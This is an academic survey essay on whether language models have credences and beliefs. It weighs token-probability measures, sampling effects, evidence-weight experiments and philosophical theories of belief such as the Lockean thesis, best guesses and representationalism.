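Keeling and Street defend three claims about credences in language models. They first argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" can't be shorthand for a claim about which token follows which, because the proposition is about a film. Many researchers also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which they distinguish from imitating a well-calibrated speaker, so they aren't merely trying to extract useful numbers.

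Keeling and Street's second claim is that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state that, together with desires, causes behaviour. Probes on a model's activations can predict whether a sentence is true with better than chance accuracy, but the information they detect may not come from a belief. If a model's desires happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe that detected those desires would also succeed.

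Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring credences may not track them. One way is to ask the model for a number. Since a program draws each word of the reply at random, the same model may report 75% once and 90% the next time. A second way is to repeat a question and count the answers. A model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials would count as about 95% confident in that answer, and one that names him in 40, Quentin Tarantino in 25 and Sofia Coppola in 35 would count as about 40% confident in Fincher. The third way is to read the model's probability for "yes" directly.

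For this last method, Keeling and Street look for a bridge principle, a rule that connects output probabilities to credences. They try the probability of "yes" alone, then of "yes" and its synonyms, then the probability of affirmations divided by the combined probability of affirmations and denials. This last formula has the same form as the Minimal Assent Connection, though they don't cite Hofweber and colleagues. They reject it because it excludes not only tokens like "triangle", which express no attitude to the proposition, but also "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do.

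The effect of this exclusion depends on which replies make up the other 0.40. If "probably" accounts for 0.25, counting it as assent would raise the credence to 0.70/0.85, or 0.82. If "probably not" accounts for the same 0.25, counting it as denial would lower the credence to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53. The Minimal Assent Connection gives 0.75 in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for excluding hedges, but doing so discards evidence about the model's degree of belief. Including hedges is also difficult, because "probably" doesn't mean the same as "yes". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability of 70% on "yes" with one of 12% on "probably" into a single degree of confidence. The problem is small when a model rarely hedges, which researchers can check by reporting how much probability the formula leaves out.

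Keeling and Street also object that equivalent questions can produce different probabilities. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, so basing a formula on either wording would be arbitrary. Using "Is it the case that p?" would be just as arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings would be less so, but they think a supporter would still have to explain why the average should match a credence.

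### Temperature and sampling

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. The ratio of Canberra to Sydney to Melbourne goes from 4 : 3 : 1 to 16 : 9 : 1, so Canberra's share among the cities rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. The credence given by the Minimal Assent Connection rises more in this example, from 0.75 to 0.90, because "yes" goes from three times as probable as "no" to nine times as probable.

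Changing the temperature changes the token probabilities but none of the network's weights. Keeling and Street reason that a model's credences, if it has any, must be encoded in its weights, so a number that moves with a user's setting can't simply be the credence. They reply that the temperature used in training is privileged, which answers the charge that the choice of temperature is arbitrary. Supporters of a more modest credal view don't need this reply, because they could claim only that the model is more confident of Canberra than of Sydney, which is true at every temperature.

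The sampling method raises the same worry for anyone who estimates credence by counting answers. Many programs use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, or top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. With a top-p threshold of 0.4, the invented model would answer "yes" every time, since "yes" alone has a probability of 0.45, and a researcher might infer complete confidence. Keeling and Street recommend setting the threshold to 1, which leaves every token in the draw. Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem. Even with both settings fixed, however, Keeling and Street find no positive account of how a credence would show up in the frequency of the answers.

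### Pooling answers that mean the same

The Minimal Assent Connection adds up the probabilities of different ways of saying "yes". Open questions need a similar sum over different ways of giving the same answer, because probability is split between names for the same thing, an effect called surface form competition. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, asked for the most populous country in North America, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

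Their remedy divides instead of adding. They take the probability of an answer after the question and divide it by its probability after a short neutral opening:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral opening)

A rare phrase has a low probability both with and without the question, so dividing one by the other largely cancels out its rarity. Suppose that after the words "The capital is" alone, the model gives Canberra 0.01 and Sydney 0.03. Canberra's score is then 0.12/0.01 = 12 and Sydney's is 0.09/0.03 = 3. Much of Sydney's probability in the original distribution would then reflect how often people write about Sydney. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method usually improved multiple-choice results. The largest GPT-3 model went from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense, but it fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on another set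 of science questions. The method was designed for choosing among answers. A score of 12 means that Canberra is 12 times as probable with the question as without it, and it can't be a credence, since credences never exceed 1.

Semantic entropy (Kuhn et al., 2023; Farquhar et al., 2024) groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how spread out the probabilities are across the groups. Suppose a model's complete answers are "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", each with a probability of 0.3, and "Sydney", with 0.4. "Sydney" is the most probable wording, but the two Canberra answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.6. The entropy falls from 1.09 over the three wordings to 0.67 over the two meanings, because some of the apparent uncertainty was only about phrasing. The combined 0.6 is a candidate for the model's credence in Canberra, but the entropy is not, since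 it would be the same if the two cities swapped probabilities.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) follows semantic entropy in using a language model to decide which answers mean the same. The procedure first merges answers that differ only in capitals, punctuation or articles. It then prompts several variants of one model to say whether two answers to the question are the same, and groups them only if every variant gives "yes" at least as much probability as "no". This applies the Minimal Assent Connection's yes-no comparison to sameness of meaning, so a researcher who pools answers this way relies on one reading of token probabilities to correct another.

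Wagner and Abend doubt that pooling will work beyond simple cases. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" clearly belong together, but it is unclear where "probably heads" should go, and a longer reply may describe several events at once. Their main objection would still apply if every answer had only one wording.

### Confidence and the best answer

In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend argue against reading the probability of events from token probabilities. They used a biased coin to distinguish matching a distribution from giving the best answer, and this distinction also applies to ordinary text. If people continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 70% of the time (an invented figure), a model continuing the text should give "are" a probability of 0.7, but a model asked for the most likely next word should give it a probability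 close to 1.

In the Canberra example, 0.50 and 0.75 came from different tasks, so there was no reason to expect them to agree. On Wagner and Abend's view, neither is the probability that Canberra is the capital, because the completion reflects what people write, including their mistakes and omissions, while the answer to the question reflects what it is best to reply. Suppose a model is only moderately sure that an economist was born on 22 March 1958. If it has no better candidate, it should still give that date every time. It should express its doubt in words, for instance by adding "but I'm not sure", and needn't give the date a lower probability.

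Wagner and Abend formalize the point with a speaker who has beliefs and a policy for turning them into words. The probability of an answer depends on both, so nobody can work out the belief from the answers without knowing the policy. For example, a speaker who says "yes" with probability 0.75 may have a credence of 0.75 and say "yes" at that rate. But the speaker's credence could also be 0.6, if they say "yes" with probability 0.6 five-eighths of the time and give the likelier answer the rest of the time.

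This is a serious problem for the Minimal Assent Connection in particular. Hofweber and colleagues confine beliefs to models that aim at the truth, which in practice mostly means chat models. Training rewards these models for giving the best answer, and therefore for putting more probability on "yes" than their confidence warrants. Many studies report that chat models give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Researchers usually treat this overconfidence as a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend think the researchers are making a category error, because the answer probabilities were never supposed to match accuracy.

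However, the argument is about an ideal model, and real training is less thorough. As long as a chat model's probabilities stay partly spread out, they may still be higher for the propositions it is surer of. A probability of 0.75 could then indicate more confidence than 0.65, even though the argument shows that we can't read it as a degree of belief of 0.75. A researcher can test this by comparing the probabilities with other evidence of the model's confidence.

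Wagner and Abend's alternative is to have the model state a probability in words or figures, which they call second-order prediction. A speaker who wants to be accurate will report the probability as it is rather than shift it towards 1. The conference's listing, headed *Position*, presents second-order prediction as the only theoretically sound method, but in the full paper Wagner and Abend limit that claim to cases where developers don't train a separate estimator. They acknowledge that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but think better training can fix this.

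Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from a hidden degree of belief, and their results give this proposal some support, since a single stated probability provided most of the predictive power in capable models. But the experiment doesn't check that number independently, because their formula sets the average stated probability equal to the hidden degree of belief, so the scale comes from the reports. Weaker models often switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong probability, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold in the form of probabilities. A supporter of the credal view could accept that, but would then have to stop looking for a single correct number between 0 and 1.

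### How much evidence a prediction is worth

Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no opinion about the coin, each should now give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should raise that to 0.60 and the second only to about 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is how many fresh observations would count for as much as the belief does.

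Researchers tested nine open-weight chat models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, on coins of unknown bias. The models saw either a list of 64 individual tosses or a summary giving only the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence, because the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), regardless of their order.

In the most direct test, the researchers picked cases in which the record and the summary led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then showed the model the same 16 new tosses after each. They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In four, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far in both cases.

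To express weight as a number of tosses, Li and colleagues varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence and in the new, and measured how strongly the final estimate followed each. They then took the ratio:

weight = m × (effect of the old proportion) / (effect of the new proportion)

Here m is the number of new tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the old proportion has four times the effect of the new one, so the weight is 16 × 4 = 64. The table gives the weights for four of the larger models under two questions that should lead to the same answer. One is how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other is how probable heads is on the next toss.

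| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every entry should be 64. Across the nine models, a record counted as 20 to 53 tosses and a summary as 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. Three that wrote out the counts and added the new tosses gave the old evidence a weight of 58 to 67, whether it came as a record or a summary. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were also near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the matching record.

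Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and estimate it afresh from the text each time. A further experiment on two 8-billion-parameter models fits this account. The researchers altered the models' activations so that they predicted heads as if they had read a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. The models could not recover the altered prediction by rereading, because no text supported it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the same kind of change lasted about as well as a prediction based on a real record.

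Li and colleagues measured a model's predictions about a coin in two ways, using the probability it gave to heads in the next line of the text and its answer to a question about the coin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-line probability closely followed a record of 64 tosses, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following the record fully and 0 ignoring it. The model's answer about the next 100 tosses hardly followed the record, with a slope of 0.02. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the answer followed it and the next-line probability did not. Because the two measures responded to different evidence, it would be wrong to treat either as a noisy measurement of a single credence in this model. The two were closer together in larger models.

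Hofweber and colleagues call their number a strength of belief partly because they expected a higher number to mean a belief that is harder to give up. These results count against that reason, since two states with the same number can differ by a factor of two in how far the same evidence moves them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* similarly reports that a belief's probability predicted a meaningful part of its stability but left substantial variation unexplained, though some of that variation may come from the propositions or the measurement method.

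A supporter of the credal view can give a good reply: a believer never has just one credence. The observer who has seen 40 tosses and the one who has seen two agree about the next toss but disagree about what to expect after ten heads in a row, and these conditional credences reflect the difference in the weight of their evidence. On this account, even a correct figure for Canberra would be only a small part of the model's credal state. Two models might both have a credence of 0.75, and a single sentence naming Sydney as the capital might lower one to 0.70 and the other to 0.30. The reply requires conditional credences to be stable enough to measure, however, and in Li and colleagues' models they changed with the layout of the evidence and the wording of the question.

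Their coin experiments tested beliefs formed from a prompt. Beliefs learned in training may behave differently, since a model answering from memory has no earlier tosses to reread. Li and colleagues propose a comparison closer to the Canberra case. Researchers would train one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on a target probability until both made the same prediction, then test whether contrary evidence changed both predictions equally.

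## How much confidence belief requires

Suppose the invented model has credences that match the shares among the three cities: 0.50 for Canberra, 0.375 for Sydney and 0.125 for Melbourne. It would still be unclear whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital, because philosophers disagree about how confident a believer has to be. Many require a high credence, while others argue that a person can sensibly believe something that is probably false.

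### The Lockean thesis

John Locke suggested that belief is a sufficiently high degree of confidence, and the philosopher Richard Foley developed the suggestion into what is now the Lockean thesis. It says that someone believes a proposition p when their credence in p is above a threshold t:

S believes p if and only if cr(p) > t

Lockeans usually set the threshold at one half or higher, because with a lower one a model could believe both a claim and its negation. The invented model has a credence of 0.50 that Canberra is the capital and therefore 0.50 that it isn't, so with a threshold of 0.4 it would believe both. If its credence must exceed a threshold of one half or more, it believes neither. A Lockean who took 0.12 as the credence would also deny that the model believes Canberra is the capital. The 0.75 from asking the model a yes-or-no question would pass a threshold of 0.7 but not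 one of 0.8.

No number between one half and 1 stands out as the right threshold. As the philosopher Rosanna Keefe notes, it would be hard to explain why belief should start at 0.749 instead of 0.75. Keefe answers that "belief" is a vague word and that some states are borderline beliefs. With language models, the probabilities also depend on the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises Canberra's share among the cities from 0.50 to about 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.9 the same model would have the belief only at the lower temperature. A Lockean therefore needs a reason for choosing one temperature, such as Keeling and Street's suggestion that the training temperature is privileged.

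### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg published the best-known problem for the Lockean thesis in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If the threshold is 0.95, a Lockean believes of each ticket that it will lose. Normally, someone who believes two things also believes that both are true, so the Lockean believes that every ticket will lose, while being certain that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery brings the problem back.

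Lockeans usually respond by giving up the principle. A person can be confident of each belief without being confident that all of them are true, because small risks of error can add up to a large one. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) follows Foley and uses such paradoxes to work out exactly how belief relates to confidence. For example, if a lottery must have more than 20 tickets before someone believes that a given ticket will lose, that person's threshold for belief is 0.95.

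A next-token distribution is like a lottery with thousands of tickets that have different chances of winning. After "The capital of Australia is", the most probable token is "the", with a probability of 0.22, so every token has at least a 0.78 chance of not coming next. If these probabilities are the model's credences about the text, and belief requires a credence of at least 0.75, then the model believes of each token that it won't come next, even though one of them must.

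Giving up the principle also has an odd result in the cities example. The model's credence is 0.625 that the capital isn't Sydney and 0.875 that it isn't Melbourne. With a threshold of 0.6, it believes each of these claims and is certain that the capital is one of the three cities, yet it doesn't believe that the capital is Canberra. A person with these beliefs would seem to have missed that together they imply it's Canberra.

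### Belief without much confidence

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue in *Belief is weak* that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely, which is compatible with having relatively little confidence in it. Their evidence is how people use "think" and "believe". For example, it is ordinary to say "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will."

The argument requires "think" and "believe" to mean the same thing. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) supports this by noting that sentences such as "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" are hard to make sense of, while "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I'm sure it is" sounds normal. Holguín finds this evidence very strong but officially defends only a theory of thinking, which is also a theory of belief if thinking and believing are the same.

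That theory allows much lower credences than Hawthorne and colleagues' summary suggests. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, in which one person, A, holds 48 and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "A" is a sensible answer, although A will probably lose. It is still sensible if there are 1,000 tickets and A holds ten while 990 others hold one each, which gives A a 1% chance. Holguín concludes that it can be rational to think something at any credence above zero.

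People don't answer "A" just because the question asks for a name. If you ask them who they are *sure* will win, they will say "no one", even though that question asks for a name too. People also say "I think A will win" without being asked.

Holguín uses a horse race to argue against Lockeans who would accommodate these cases by letting the threshold vary with the proposition and the conversation. One person gives horses A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. Only the first person can sensibly think that A will win, because the second considers B more likely. Yet the second person is more confident of A, and 45% passes any threshold that 40% passes, so a threshold can't produce this result. Similarly, a model could lose its belief if a change of prompt raised its credence in Canberra from 0.40 to 0.45 and its credence in Sydney from 0.35 to 0.50.

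On this view, rational belief depends on how an answer's probability compares with its rivals'. Someone thinks that p when p is their guess about the question at hand or follows from that guess. A rational guess never leaves out an answer that is at least as probable as one it includes. The invented model could rationally think that the capital is Canberra, that it is Canberra or Sydney, or merely that it is one of the three. It couldn't rationally think that the capital is Sydney, or think only that it is Canberra or Melbourne.

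Critics doubt that ordinary language supports such a weak notion of belief. In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke argues that other everyday expressions for belief fail the tests of weakness that "believe" and "think" are supposed to pass. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the view faces a problem with beliefs in conditionals, such as the belief that if the capital isn't Canberra, it is Sydney. Holguín concedes that philosophers may have been studying a different attitude, such as being sure. Part of the dispute would then be verbal, but anyone who says that a model believes something would still have to specify which attitude they mean.

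### What makes a guess good

The most probable statement is often a bad guess. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) ask where a student, Latif, will go to law school. Of the students with the same offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a more natural guess than "not Yale", which sounds strange despite being much more likely to be true. "Yale or Harvard" also sounds better than "Yale, Stanford or NYU", although it is slightly less probable (68% against 70%).

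Dorst and Mandelkern explain these judgements as a trade-off between being right and being informative. They propose a formula for the expected value of a guess:

value = P(p) × J^I

P(p) is the probability that the guess is true, and I is the proportion of possible answers that the guess rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values an informative answer. "Canberra" rules out two of the three cities, so its I is 2/3. The table applies the formula to the invented model's credences.

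| Guess | Probability | Value at J = 1 | Value at J = 3 | Value at J = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Sydney | 0.375 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Canberra or Sydney | 0.875 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Canberra or Melbourne | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| One of the three | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a guesser who doesn't value information, the best guess is "one of the three". The best guess becomes "Canberra or Sydney" when J reaches about 1.5, and "Canberra" when J reaches about 5.4. "Sydney" is never the best guess, because "Canberra" rules out just as many cities and is more probable.

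If beliefs are best guesses, then what a model believes depends on the value of J as well as on its credences. Holguín also thinks that two people with identical credences can believe different things. When asked about the same race, one may reasonably say "A" and the other "I have no idea". Holguín attributes the difference to a choice, possibly an unconscious one, rather than to any wider difference in how the two would bet or behave. On the dispositional view, by contrast, belief consists mostly of tendencies to bet and behave in particular ways.

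A next-token distribution can therefore show at most which beliefs would be rational for the model. We might treat a chat model's answer to "Which city do you think is the capital?" as the choice, but a base model in the middle of a sentence doesn't obviously choose anything. The sampling program picks a token at random, and it would pick "Sydney" about three times for every four times it picked "Canberra".

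### Belief relative to a question

Holguín treats belief as a relation between a believer, a proposition and a question. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, had already proposed that belief depends on a question, though for different reasons. For Yalcin, a question divides the possibilities into groups, and a state of belief rules some of those groups in or out without distinguishing between possibilities in the same group.

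A lecture handout by Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, illustrates the idea with Robert Stalnaker's absent-minded detective, who believes that the butler committed the crime but has overlooked the chauffeur. If only one person did it, the butler's guilt implies that the chauffeur is innocent. But on Yalcin's account, the detective has settled the question "the butler or not?" and has no settled view on "the butler, the chauffeur or neither?" Considering the second question might even weaken the detective's belief about the butler. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, agree that this approach can explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but argue that closely related problems remain.

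Yalcin's account doesn't specify which answer a believer should accept, and the best-guess view adds a rule for choosing one. In the Canberra example, this rule gives a different verdict for each question.

| Question | Probabilities | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three cities is the capital? | Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.375, Melbourne 0.125 | Canberra |
| Is Canberra the capital or not? | Canberra 0.50, not Canberra 0.50 | a tie |
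| Is Canberra the capital or not, if Perth is also a candidate? | Canberra 0.48, not Canberra 0.52 | not Canberra |
| Which token comes next? | "the" 0.22, Canberra 0.12, "a" 0.10, and so on | "the" |

The third row supposes that Perth had a probability of 0.01 in the original distribution, which lowers Canberra's share to 0.12/0.25. This reverses the verdict on the yes-or-no question, but "Canberra" would still be the best answer to "Which city?" In an exact tie, Holguín says a rational believer takes neither side. Dorst and Mandelkern would allow either answer, just as they allow someone to guess that a fair coin will land heads.

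"The" is the model's best guess only when the question is which token comes next. A model could expect "the" to come next and also think that Canberra is the capital without contradiction, just as you could expect a friend to begin an answer with "well" and still know what the friend will say. On Holguín's account, the context in which someone says "the model thinks Canberra is the capital" determines the relevant question, and in a conversation about geography that question will normally be about cities. But a base model learned only to predict tokens, so a critic could say that "Which token comes next?" is the only question it ever answers, and that the question about cities exists only in the researcher's mind.

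Alternatives also explain why an answer's probability can matter less than how the remaining probability is distributed. Mandelkern imagines that Susie holds 450 of 1,000 lottery tickets. If 550 other people hold one each, you can think that Susie will win, but if Billie holds all 550, you should think that Billie will. For the same reason, a model that gives Canberra 0.12 and Sydney 0.88 doesn't believe that Canberra is the capital, but it may if the other 0.88 is spread thinly over hundreds of towns.

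Treating belief as relative to a question also offers a way out of the lottery paradox. You can believe that ticket 1 will lose relative to the question "Will ticket 1 win?", and likewise for every other ticket. But each of these beliefs answers a different question, so you can't combine them into the belief that all the tickets will lose. A rational person's beliefs relative to any one question are consistent and can be combined.

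### Is a lead of 0.03 enough?

Canberra leads Sydney by only 0.03 in the full distribution. Defenders of weak belief can accept a belief based on so small a lead, absurd as that may seem, because they think people can believe something without being confident of it. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning and Benji 38%, and counts "Ajax" as a good guess. Someone who finds the lead too small can answer "Canberra or Sydney" instead, which is equally rational.

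The figure of 0.03 also understates Canberra's lead. Among the cities alone, the lead is 0.125, and Canberra is a third more probable than Sydney. Dorst and Mandelkern observe that people tend to avoid guesses that separate answers with similar probabilities. They explain this with a measure of how distinctive a guess is, which is the ratio of its value to that of its closest rival, at whichever J makes the ratio largest. For the invented model, the ratio is 1.33 for "Canberra", 1.24 for "Canberra or Sydney" and 1.14 for "one of the three", so "Canberra" stands out most. If the shares were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.13, "Canberra" would score 1.02 and "Canberra or Sydney" 1.31, so the more cautious guess would be the natural one.

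These replies make it reasonable to call "Canberra" the model's best guess, but the belief isn't very useful for predicting what the model will do. As Holguín accepts, someone who thinks a horse will win when it has a 10% chance shouldn't bet on it at even odds or make plans that assume it will win. Similarly, a model with a credence of 0.50 in Canberra should check before it books a flight it can't cancel. The best-guess view also doesn't distinguish a model that recalled the capital from one that merely favoured a likely-looking city, although some experiments on factual recall try to separate the two.

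### When the best guess changes with the wording

A change of wording sometimes changes the question. Holguín imagines that James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance each of being in Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The best answer to "Which city is he in?" is London, but the best answer to "Which country is he in?" is Germany. A model that gave both answers could be giving the best answer to each question, so it would not necessarily be confused about where London is.

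However, as Holguín admits, nobody would say, "I think Bond is in London, not in a German city, and I also think he is in Germany, not Britain." If belief depended on the question being asked, we might expect this to sound sensible. Holguín replies that people miss other shifts of meaning too. "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English" sounds contradictory, although it is true if Ann could learn Finnish but hasn't. Anyone who denies that belief depends on the question also has to explain why "London" and "Germany" are both good answers when the questions come up separately.

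Holguín's reply doesn't cover a model that names Canberra after "The capital of Australia is" and Sydney after "Australia's capital city is". Both prompts are about which city is the capital, so the possible answers are the same. A supporter of the best-guess view has to say that the model's credences, and therefore its best guess, changed between the prompts. That may be true, but then it is misleading to say what the model believes without mentioning the prompt. One could average the credences over many wordings, or treat the model as a case of in-between believing.

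The Lockean thesis handles small shifts in credence from rewording better than the best-guess view does. If a new wording moves the credences in Canberra and Sydney from 0.45 and 0.43 to 0.43 and 0.45, the best guess switches to Sydney. With a Lockean threshold above one half, the model has no belief about which city is the answer under either wording. But the best-guess view has an advantage when the temperature changes, because the most probable city stays the same at every temperature.

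### Believing and asserting

If someone asks who will win a lottery in which A holds 48 of 100 tickets, "I think A will" is a good answer, but "A will win" is not. Hawthorne and colleagues argue that thinking something likely is enough for believing it but not for asserting it, which requires something closer to complete confidence. Holguín makes the same distinction and adds that we shouldn't treat a weak belief as an established fact when we make decisions.

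A chat model with a credence of 0.50 in Canberra could therefore believe that Canberra is the capital and still be wrong to assert it flatly. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" would express its state much better. Wagner and Abend recommend the same kind of reply, but for different reasons.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that some statements that could easily be true are absurd to assert, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise the absurdity, using 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

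Zheng and colleagues asked language models whether an imaginary speaker, Robin, made sense when she said things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Across 200 such examples, the models generally judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. Models accepted her words more often in this case, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with increases of 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. Most of the models therefore distinguished asserting a sentence from merely saying it.

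The researchers then asked the models when a speaker may assert something. Under one rule, people should assert only what they believe, and under another, only what they have good evidence for. The two rules conflict for someone who has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes it is unsafe. Nearly all the models answered that she could say the skywalk was unsafe. Overall, the answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief rule best, while those from the K2 models, when they reasoned, fitted both rules equally well.

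But the models didn't apply their own rule consistently. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say the paradoxical sentence in each. Separately, they asked which situation she was probably in if she had said it. With reasoning, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin wouldn't have said it, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. The Qwen and Claude models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and were not working out what Robin must believe. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger proprietary models might behave differently.

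These results concern the models' judgements about Robin, so they don't show whether a model believes its own statements. They also don't show how strong a belief an assertion requires, because the main comparisons varied Robin's beliefs and evidence, not her confidence. If belief is as weak as Holguín suggests, a rule that allows people to assert whatever they believe would let Robin announce that A will win when A holds 48 of 100 tickets. An experiment that varied Robin's confidence could show whether the models' judgements allow this or require a speaker to be more confident.

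## The representational view: belief as an internal state that is used

If two models gave the same answers to every question and made the same choices, a dispositionalist would have little reason to say they have different beliefs. On the representational view, their beliefs could still differ, because a system's beliefs depend on the internal states that produce its answers.

Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known form. On his account, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge has a stored representation with that content which plays the causal role of a belief. It combines with a wish for beer to send the person to the kitchen, and with other beliefs to produce new ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) draws two conditions from Fodor's work. A representation must affect what the system does, and its effects must resemble ordinary reasoning.

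Fred Dretske's account of belief starts from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On his strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that p only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. But a thermometer doesn't believe anything. In later work, Dretske held that a state that indicates something becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. The metal strip in a thermostat comes close to meeting this condition. It bends as the temperature changes and controls the heating for that reason, but it got that control from an engineer rather than through learning.

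Dretske's strict definition doesn't work well for a single fixed fact. Canberra is Australia's capital whatever state a model is in, so every state would carry that information. Researchers avoid this problem by testing many statements and looking for a state that is present when a statement is true and absent when it is false.

### When output and belief come apart

Suppose the invented model has an internal state that represents Canberra as Australia's capital, and that it uses this state when it answers questions about ambassadors or books flights. On the representational view, it believes that Canberra is the capital, even though "Canberra" has a probability of only 0.12 after "The capital of Australia is". The probability may be low just because other parts of the network make "the" more likely at that point.

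Conversely, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 because it has memorised the sentence as a string of words, the way a child might learn a song in a foreign language. If it has no state that represents Canberra as a capital, a representationalist would deny that it has the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the answer depends on what representation requires. Memorised text would be enough if representing a fact only meant carrying information about it, but might not be if representation also required reasoning about the world.

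A belief can also exist without being active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a system has even when it isn't using them, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. A model could therefore have a stored belief about Canberra that a particular prompt fails to activate.

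The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that believing something requires being able to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so on this argument the stored state would not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's activations do change as it reads new evidence in a prompt, so the model could have occurrent beliefs even if it had no dispositional ones.

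Finding a state with the right content doesn't establish belief either because, as Chalmers notes, a system can represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. A text predictor's state might also represent what the writer thinks. A model completing the sentence about the mistaken tourist may represent Sydney only as the tourist's answer.

### Information and use

Many theories of what an internal state represents rely on information, use or both. In Chalmers's terms, information depends on what is upstream of a state (its causes), and use depends on what is downstream (its effects). A state that is active whenever a picture shows a cat carries information about cats. If amplifying the state makes the system talk about cats, the system also uses it in a way that suits a representation of cats. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract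 concepts such as democracy. He thinks use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents.

Researchers measure the information in an activation with a probe, and they measure its use by changing the activation and seeing how the output changes. Chalmers argues that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, because researchers decide that an activation represents a fact by looking at its effect on the answer.

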